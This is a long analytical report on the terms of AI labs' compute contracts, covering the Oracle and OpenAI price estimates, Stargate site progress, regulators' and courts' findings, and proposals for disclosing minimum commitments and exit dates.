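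### Is $300 billion a plausible price?

The reported terms of OpenAI's contract with Oracle are $300 billion over five years for about 4.5 gigawatts. A rough calculation can test them. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts including cooling, a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips. At $3 an hour each, those chips cost $13.1 billion a year. For 4.5 gigawatts over five years, that comes to $296 billion.

The match is so close partly because the inputs are convenient. Abilene provides a real measurement of power per chip. Crusoe, which built the site, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia chips per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI estimates facility power at 147 megawatts per building, or 2.9 kilowatts per chip. The result therefore depends on whether the 4.5 gigawatts refers to IT power or facility power, and Epoch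 AI warns that companies haven't been consistent about this.

Prices move even more. Tunguz (2026), citing a rental index, reported that the price of renting Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later. In November the median advertised price for the newest group of chips was $5.45, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

| Inputs | Chips per gigawatt | Price per chip-hour | 4.5 GW for five years |
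|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 500,000 | $3.00 | $296bn |
| Facility power, March 2026 price | 340,000 | $2.31 | $155bn |
| IT power, March 2026 price | 485,000 | $2.31 | $221bn |
| Facility power, November 2026 price | 340,000 | $5.45 | $365bn |
| IT power, November 2026 price | 485,000 | $5.45 | $521bn |

All these results assume that OpenAI has the full capacity for all five years. If Oracle delivered the capacity evenly over the first two years and the end date stayed the same, each total would fall by a fifth.

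None of the sourced prices quite matches OpenAI's terms, which were agreed in 2025 and run for several years. The index and the November median reflect what customers paid or were offered in 2026, mostly for short rentals. SemiAnalysis tracks prices for contracts of up to five years, but it leaves those columns blank in its public table and sells the figures to clients. Many of the chips will also be Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin model, which will differ in price and power use from the chips at Abilene.

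Working backwards from the $300 billion total gives $3.14 per chip-hour if the 4.5 gigawatts is IT power and $4.47 if it is facility power. The lower price is easier to believe for a 2025 contract.

Oracle's planned sites also suggest that the contract's 4.5 gigawatts refers to IT power. The contract starts in 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. Abilene will have been running for over a year by then, so it probably falls under an earlier agreement. The four other sites where Oracle is to own the hardware have 6.9 gigawatts of planned facility power. Dividing by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual ratio of facility power to IT power, gives 4.9 gigawatts of IT power, which is fairly close to the contract's figure.

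Construction costs can rule out the lowest results in the table. At $300 billion, OpenAI would pay Oracle $67 billion for each gigawatt over five years. Epoch AI puts the cost of building a gigawatt at $30 billion to $38 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given $50 billion as a possible cost, according to The Information. Oracle would therefore have money left for electricity, staff and interest. At $155 billion, it would receive only $34 billion for each gigawatt and could hardly recover its costs within the contract. At $521 billion, it would receive $116 billion, and OpenAI would have had good reason to find another supplier.

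*Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), an online essay, interprets Anthropic's 2025 deal for Google chips as about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts, or $10 billion a gigawatt a year. The Oracle contract's price is similar, at $13.3 billion. So $300 billion is a believable price for all the capacity, but the comparison would give the same result if the contract had a $100 billion minimum and a $300 billion ceiling.

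### What companies said about Abilene, and what others saw

Abilene is the first large Stargate site. The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | What the companies said | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips | Building 1 nearly finished, with cooling in place |
| September 2025 | The first phase, meaning Buildings 1 and 2, was "live" | Building 1 complete, trucks and equipment still at Building 2 |
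| March and April 2026 | 200 MW was operational on 22 April | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March |
| July to September 2026 | Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings, or 618 MW, by 10 September | Buildings 5 to 8 roofed in late July, with work continuing inside |
| November 2026 | The campus was "nearly complete" on 20 November | No newer high-resolution image; Epoch AI had estimated completion for 1 November |

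The companies' statements in September 2025 probably suggested more progress than the evidence supports. Crusoe's announcement didn't state outright that both buildings were fully running, and Epoch AI dates the second to late December. Cleanview describes the first 200 megawatts as "energized" in September, but a building can have power before it has all its chips.

Epoch AI made the opposite mistake on 17 April 2026, when it raised its count of running buildings from two to four because two more looked finished. Five days later, Oracle posted that only 200 megawatts was operational, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it went back to two. Epoch AI had counted the cooling units correctly, but it couldn't see whether the chips were working.

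On 29 April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its target of "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States. The seven US Stargate sites then had about 0.3 gigawatts of facility power in operation, all at Abilene. Both figures can be right, because a company can secure capacity by contract years before it is built.

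Chip deliveries provide another check. Oracle's co-chief executive said the company delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in the quarter to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, Constellation Research reported. That implies about 69,000 in the previous quarter. Together with 100,000 for the first two buildings, the two quarters' deliveries total about 300,000 chips, which is consistent with Crusoe's figures because six buildings with 50,000 chips each would hold the same number.

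Going by the same numbers, Epoch AI seems to have been slightly early in dating Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May. They need 100,000 chips, and Oracle had delivered only 69,000 by the end of that month. The building permits had given March as the completion date, and the buildings still weren't online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The date for Buildings 7 and 8 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it from the pace of earlier construction, and Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete" 19 days after that date, so the last confirmed figure is 618 megawatts, not 824.

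An outsider can also compare the site with Oracle's accounts. Oracle has to disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, a threshold of $6.7 billion in the financial year to May 2026. Abilene had an average of about 120 megawatts running that year, based on Epoch AI's dates, which would have cost about $1.6 billion if OpenAI paid the same price as under the $300 billion contract. For the year to May 2027, the average rises to about 680 megawatts and the cost to $9.1 billion, almost exactly 10% of the revenue Oracle expects. Capacity delivered at other sites could take OpenAI above the threshold.

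Abilene may have cost more than Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion. Cleanview reported that Crusoe's chief executive said the company's data centres cost $19.2 billion a gigawatt including their gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. If he meant a gigawatt of IT power, using his figure instead of Epoch AI's $12 billion raises the total to about $37 billion.

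### Shackelford and the remaining sites

The next test of Oracle's delivery is in Shackelford County, about 20 kilometres from Abilene, where the developer Vantage is building ten data centres with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Vantage promised to hand over the first in late 2026. In April the satellite analysis company SynMax judged 2027 more realistic, while OpenAI and Oracle said they were on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

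SynMax saw activity on only one building plot in early April. Epoch AI saw steel frames for three buildings on 14 April. Construction may have moved quickly between those dates, or the analysts may have read similar images differently. By 4 September, Epoch AI could see five roofed buildings, with cooling being installed in three of them, but saw none in operation.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, last updated in July, estimates that the first building will be fully operational in August 2027. This adds six months for installing and testing equipment to the February 2027 completion date in a state building filing. On 20 November, Oracle said it would hand over the first racks of Vera Rubin chips there in the coming weeks. The two dates are for different stages, so they don't contradict each other. At Abilene, about three months passed between the first racks and a fully operational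 building. At the same pace, Shackelford's first building would be ready around March 2027, which would make Epoch AI's estimate about five months too late.

In the same statement Oracle called the site "fully permitted". That had become true only the day before, when Texas approved 2,582 megawatts of gas engines for the campus, as Thomas reported in a second article. The earlier permit covered 709 megawatts, enough for about three of the ten buildings, so the wait for the larger approval probably didn't delay the first ones. The power company VoltaGrid holds the permit.

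The New Mexico and Wisconsin sites matter more for the contract as a whole, because they account for 3.5 of the 6.9 gigawatts planned outside Abilene. In September Oracle was still applying for an air permit in New Mexico and discussing grid power with Wisconsin's regulator, according to 龙. Oracle said that neither site affected its revenue forecast for the year to May 2027. That is plausible, since Epoch AI doesn't expect either site to be finished before late 2028, but it is little evidence of whether Oracle can deliver the full 4.5 gigawatts on time.

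### What a building can't show

A photograph doesn't show the price, the minimum commitment or who may cancel. Even steady construction is poor evidence that the original customer is still committed. In early 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 megawatts, so an outsider who later saw new buildings there could have wrongly attributed them to OpenAI.

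One site can also serve several customers, as SpaceX's Colossus data centres serve both xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much. A single lab can use many sites too. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Abilene had the equivalent of about 255,000 at the end of 2025, so most of OpenAI's compute was probably elsewhere.

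Installed computing capacity isn't always available. Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling, according to press reports cited by Cleanview. A contract may or may not reduce OpenAI's bill for those days.

Finding the tenant often means tracing several companies. At Abilene, a land record alone would lead to Lancium. According to Baxtel, Lancium owns the campus, and Crusoe built the data centres and leases them to Oracle, which runs them for OpenAI.

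Local officials may know the tenant's name but have agreed not to disclose it. In Pima County, Arizona, officials signed a non-disclosure agreement about a data-centre plan called Project Blue. County supervisors voted in June 2025 to sell land for it. Residents learned the following month that Amazon's cloud business was the intended customer, after local reporters found the name in a county memo.

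## What regulators and courts have seen, and whether more should be public

Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over a contract it would never publish. Since 2024, competition authorities have read several of the industry's most important compute agreements, but they have published few of the financial terms.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to produce documents about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to supply every agreement, including schedules and side letters (private supplements to a main contract), and senior managers' papers on exclusivity since the start of 2022.

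A year later, FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In each partnership, the AI developer had promised to spend a large part of the cloud company's investment on that company's services. The staff gave only amounts that the press had already reported.

| Commitment | Amount in the FTC report | Later amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Microsoft | "Billions" | a further $250bn, announced October 2025 |
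| Anthropic to Amazon | at least $4bn | at least $110.0bn, signed April 2026 |
| Anthropic to Google | at least $3bn | at least $121.3bn, as amended up to October 2026 |

The FTC's staff had the contracts, so they presumably knew the exact amounts. But the FTC must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information when it publishes a study, so it combined or anonymised its findings and blacked out parts of its quotations. The figures also soon became outdated. Anthropic's $4 billion commitment to Amazon covered five years, or $0.8 billion a year, while its 2026 minimum averages $11 billion a year.

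The report is more useful on terms other than the amount:

- More than one partnership limited what the developer could offer to other cloud companies. In at least one, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it.
- Some discounts on compute were much larger than certain advertised ones. Google, for comparison, publicly offered about 56% off some AI machines for a three-year commitment. The staff didn't know whether other large customers had negotiated similar discounts. Anyone who estimates a lab's bill from list prices will probably get too high a figure.
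- One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and the developer's cloud spending were separate decisions. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.
- One cloud company expected to lose little if its partner failed, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

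The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the agency published none of the contracts. In its August 2025 review, *Cloud and Competition Policy*, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

### Three British merger decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the same three partnerships to decide whether any counted as a merger. It closed all three cases for lack of jurisdiction, each for a different reason (*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024; *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024; *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

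| Partnership | Decision date | Why the CMA closed the case | Compute terms it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales were below £70m, and the two companies' share of supply was too small | Amazon's share of Anthropic's compute |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Google couldn't materially influence Anthropic's policy | Size and length of the commitment; Google's share of the compute |
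| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but hadn't gained control | Delivery dates and details of new capacity |

Neither of Anthropic's compute agreements was exclusive. The CMA thought Anthropic had spread its purchases to avoid depending on one supplier. The Google agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for its business decisions.

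OpenAI was in a weaker position because a 2023 agreement, which runs for about eight years, required it to buy dedicated supercomputers and get all its other compute from Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced much of this exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to the further $250 billion.

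The CMA found that, even after the January change, Microsoft could use compute "to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI". Part of the evidence came from OpenAI, which first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, then later in the inquiry gave examples of how Microsoft could use its position as a supplier to apply pressure. OpenAI was renegotiating with Microsoft at the time and had a reason to emphasise its dependence. But the CMA also relied on Microsoft's internal documents, which makes the finding more credible.

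Readers can work out one of the redacted figures. The CMA removed the amount that Microsoft invested in March 2021 but gave $1 billion for 2019, $10 billion for 2023 and a total of $13 billion for all three, so the missing figure is $2 billion. Readers can't work out the compute commitments this way because the CMA published no total for them.

In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed a side letter that gave Google rights such as advising Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA first learned of these rights about 18 months later, on 18 April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

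An authority that learns of a deal too late can lose its power to act. The CMA normally has four months from the deal's completion or from notice of the main facts, whichever is later. By the time it investigated Microsoft, it could no longer challenge the influence that Microsoft had acquired in 2019. It could only examine whether that influence had since become control, which took 15 months and a review of large volumes of internal documents, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

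None of the decisions means that the CMA considered the partnerships harmless. If the Amazon case failed today, it would probably be for a different reason, because £70 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

### Evidence from lawsuits

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, over its change from a non-profit, put some of Microsoft's figures on the public record. A jury in California rejected the suit in May 2026, Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported. By then the jurors had heard several numbers about the partnership:

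- Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI was "upwards of $100 billion", including its investment commitments, data-centre equipment and hosting, according to GeekWire.
- Wetter put the revenue that Microsoft had received through the relationship at about $9.5 billion, Quartz (2026) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said OpenAI had received reduced prices for compute early on.
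- Planning documents from early 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion on Microsoft's investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That equals the reported cap on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI in the FTC's report.

The $100 billion is Microsoft's own spending and doesn't measure what OpenAI owes. Subtracting the $13 billion of investment commitments leaves at least $87 billion for infrastructure and hosting. Some of that infrastructure will serve OpenAI for years, and Microsoft could use it for other customers, so the figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's $250 billion commitment.

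The $9.5 billion in Wetter's recorded testimony is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025. They show costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, which suggests Microsoft received about $16 billion in that year alone. The testimony may have used an earlier cut-off date or a narrower definition of revenue. Wetter was under oath and had a strong reason to be accurate, but a news report of the testimony may leave out what the figure covers.

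Trials are an unreliable source of contract terms because the parties present the evidence they need to win. Musk's case was about OpenAI's purpose and structure, so the price of its compute was a side issue. Judges can also seal exhibits that contain trade secrets.

A lawsuit by ChatGPT users concerns the contract more directly, accusing Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. If the rest of the case continues, the users' lawyers may obtain the exclusivity terms, but a court order would probably keep any prices confidential.

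Investors have also sued suppliers over their disclosures. In January 2026 an Ohio carpenters' pension fund sued Oracle in New York on behalf of people who had bought $18 billion of its bonds the previous September. The fund alleged that Oracle had failed to tell them how much more it would need to borrow for AI data centres. In August shareholders sued Microsoft's leaders, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's AI products and its partnership with OpenAI, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*.

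These allegations are unproven. The Oracle complaint is about the company's borrowing, so even if the bondholders win, the case might not reveal OpenAI's minimum commitment. Most US investor suits end in dismissal or settlement, and the underlying contracts then seldom become public.

### What AI laws require on compute

AI laws deal with how much computation a developer uses to train a model, not with how it pays for the machines.

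| Law | In force | What it requires on compute | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Records of training computation, training time and energy use; a notice when a model passes 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities can ask for the records |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Nothing beyond a test of 10^26 operations for who is covered | Nobody; the developer applies the test itself |
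| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same kind of test | Nobody; the developer applies the test itself |

The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for these records. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but both still have to comply with the Act. The Commission can also demand further information it needs to check compliance. That might include a compute contract if, for example, the contract gave a supplier access to a model. The Act doesn't require a developer to report a contract's price, minimum, length or cancellation terms.

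California's and New York's laws concentrate on safety plans and serious incidents. Neither reaches contract terms.

A training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations also costs very little compared with a frontier lab's contracts, so knowing that a model passed the threshold reveals almost nothing about what its developer owes. If 100,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would finish the run in about 29 days. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $208 million, or 0.3% of Anthropic's $70.7 billion in commitments for the 12 months after September 2026.

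President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters to the Commerce Department, including their location and total computing power. Companies did not have to report payments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Labs voluntarily disclose little of this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The index covers compute topics such as the amount of computation, the hardware and who provided it, so a company could get full marks on compute without disclosing any minimum commitments.

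### The case for secrecy

Labs and suppliers mainly argue that publication would weaken their negotiating position. Microsoft and OpenAI asked the CMA to remove text for reasons of commercial confidentiality, and Anthropic redacted its chip prices. For example, if AMD knew exactly what Anthropic paid Google, it would know the smallest discount it needed to offer Anthropic.

Publishing prices can hurt the customers it is meant to help. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete companies actually charged. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each company could now see its rivals' discounts and had less reason to offer its own. Only a few companies can supply a frontier lab, so publishing compute prices could also raise them.

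This is a good reason to keep unit prices secret, but a weaker one for hiding minimums and exit dates. Anthropic published its three cloud minimums without giving a price per chip. Disclosing other terms can still reveal something about price, because an outsider who knows a contract's total, length and capacity can estimate it, as with OpenAI's Oracle contract. But such an estimate can easily be wrong by a third or more, so it is little help to a supplier deciding whether to cut its price by 5%.

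Data-centre owners also cite security. A detailed site plan could help a saboteur or thief, and some of these buildings hold labs' model files, which are worth billions of dollars. This justifies withholding floor plans, network layouts and the location of particular models, but not a cancellation date or the locations of the largest sites, which Epoch AI already publishes.

Compute orders can also reveal a lab's plans. If a rival saw Anthropic double its order for 2028, it could infer how much demand Anthropic expected and when it might train a larger model. Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers could learn this from its orders. The FTC found that one cloud company had internally described its partnership as offering a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

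Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the labs' largest competitors, already have this information as suppliers. Secrecy therefore mainly disadvantages smaller rivals and the public. But publication would still let OpenAI and Anthropic learn new things about each other.

Some people who worry about AI safety are cautious about disclosure for a different reason: it could make competition between labs more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams competing to build a powerful AI first, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners to catch up.

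Compute commitments are only a rough indicator of capability, and labs already announce the largest figure they can. Publishing the minimum a lab must spend would often make it look less far ahead to its rivals. If OpenAI saw that Anthropic's $120.5 billion deal with SpaceX bound Anthropic to only about $21.7 billion from December 2026, OpenAI would have less reason to respond with a huge order.

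### The case for publication

In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI companies were becoming more closely tied to one another and to credit markets, so a fall in AI share prices could also cause losses on loans. A lender that financed a data centre may have read the tenant's lease but probably hasn't seen the tenant's other contracts, so several lenders could each assume they will be paid first when not all of them can be.

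A pension fund that buys Oracle's bonds has no way to ask OpenAI about its exit rights, so it would need these details to be public. Banks that negotiate directly with a borrower can demand them before they lend. Lenders could therefore reply that they don't need the details published, and that publishing them might start a panic over a temporary problem.

Supporters of stronger competition policy worry that AI could lock in the dominance of large technology companies, as Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in 2023. The FTC found that a cloud company wrote internally that year that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods. Start-ups could plan better if they knew how much capacity the largest labs had reserved and when the reservations ended. FTC staff also thought that labs might accept longer spending commitments than they wanted because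 suppliers packaged those commitments with investment and scarce chips.

A competition authority can order companies to produce their contracts, so it might not need them to be published. But it has to know that there is something to ask for, and the CMA's experience with the 2022 side letter shows that an authority may not know.

Grid planners and utility customers want to know whether a data centre will use the power it requests. The drop in requests at AEP Ohio suggests that financial commitments are a better guide than applications, but utilities can obtain those commitments directly, as AEP Ohio did. A planner needs to know the megawatts, the opening date and the date when the tenant can leave, and would learn little more from the total price of the compute contract.

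#### Whether fixed bills make it harder to slow down

If a lab delayed a model because of a safety problem, it would still owe its suppliers the minimum payment. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of leading labs wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Large fixed bills could strengthen those incentives.

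Anthropic has warned investors that it needs growth to meet its commitments, which supports part of the argument. Kahn reported that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue from customers at the end of June 2026. That was equal to about 4% of its fixed and minimum purchase commitments on the same date.

But a lab that paused training could keep selling its existing models, and it could use the idle chips to serve more customers or to study the safety problem. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion a year, its compute commitments for the following 12 months would be only slightly higher, at $70.7 billion. The commitments due from late 2027 to 2030 average $117 billion a year, which would leave a gap of $49 billion a year. Anthropic's $147 billion of cash, investments and unused credit would cover that gap for three years,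 not counting salaries and other costs.

Anthropic could probably afford to delay one model by six months or a year. A longer pause would be much harder, because customers might move to a competitor's newer models and Google could defer some of its financing if Anthropic missed its revenue targets. OpenAI, the lab outsiders know least about, probably has less room to delay and may be under the most pressure. Its revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, and its Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, although payments start slowly.

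Publishing the terms wouldn't remove this pressure, and could increase it if investors saw exactly how quickly a delay would use up a lab's cash. But it would let others compare a lab's promise to stop in an emergency with what stopping would cost. If the cost looked too high, the lab and its suppliers could agree to postpone minimum payments during a safety pause. Suppliers would charge for that right, but the price might be small compared with the value of the contract.

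### Four ways to disclose more

Each proposal would fill a different gap.

| Proposal | Who would see the terms | Gap it would close | Gap it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard table of minimums and exit dates | Everyone | Totals that mix firm and cancellable money | Unlisted labs |
| Confidential filing with a regulator | The regulator; the public would see totals | Unlisted labs and side letters | Claims about a single contract |
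| Publication after a delay | Everyone, some years later | Old claims that nobody can test | What a lab owes now |
| Reports by cloud companies | The regulator | Capacity with no known user | Chips and buildings that labs lease directly |

The standard table would be the easiest to introduce. A listed company would give the minimum, the maximum, the earliest exit date and the main conditions for each large compute contract or group of similar contracts. Anthropic would have to show the firm minimum for its SpaceX agreements beside the much larger maximum. Companies already need these numbers for their accounts, so the extra cost should be small.

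The rule would have settled most of the disagreement over Anthropic's totals on the day the prospectus came out. It would need precise definitions, because otherwise a company could classify a conditional contract as firm to impress suppliers or as cancellable to reassure investors. It also wouldn't apply to OpenAI until OpenAI listed.

A confidential filing could cover OpenAI sooner. Large hedge funds already report their borrowing to the SEC on a confidential form, and the SEC publishes totals for the industry. A regulator could use a similar form to collect compute contracts and side letters from every lab above a certain size, though this would probably need new legislation in the United States. The existing system of merger notices can't replace such a form because a cloud contract isn't an acquisition. The system also doesn't cover every acquisition. An earlier FTC study, described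 in the FTC's partnership report, found that five large technology companies had completed 616 acquisitions that fell outside it.

The drawback is that the public would have to trust the regulator to notice problems and act on them. Although the FTC had the contracts for its study, it published press estimates of the amounts. Publishing industry totals would also be a problem when two or three labs dominate them, because each lab could subtract its own figures and estimate its rivals'.

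Delayed publication would address the argument about bargaining. The Federal Reserve names banks that borrow from its discount window, but only after about two years, when the information is less likely to cause a run. In 2024 the CMA redacted the size of Anthropic's commitment to Google. By late 2026 Anthropic had published its minimum commitment under a newer, far larger contract, so revealing the old amount now seems unlikely to harm either company.

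Publishing old contracts would help analysts estimate the terms of new ones. They could compare earlier estimates with the real terms and learn, for example, whether labs usually commit to a third of the headline amount or nearly all of it. A fixed delay before publication works badly for very long contracts, because a price agreed in 2026 may still apply in 2036. Publishing the minimum commitment and exit terms after two years, and the unit price only when the contract ends, would avoid most of that problem.

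Reports from cloud companies would cover customers that don't file their own, including foreign labs. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, under which cloud companies would report foreign customers that train large AI models. A version for contracts would have each supplier report its largest AI customers, the capacity it had reserved for them and their minimum payments.

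Suppliers may not know who ends up using the capacity. Oracle would name OpenAI as its customer at Abilene, but TeraWulf's tenant at Lake Mariner is Fluidstack, which leases the site for Anthropic's use. The form would have to ask for the end user as well as the tenant. If labs filed too, the regulator could match the two reports, as European regulators do with derivatives trades, which both sides generally have to report. It could then find double counting and missing contracts without waiting for a dispute to reach court.
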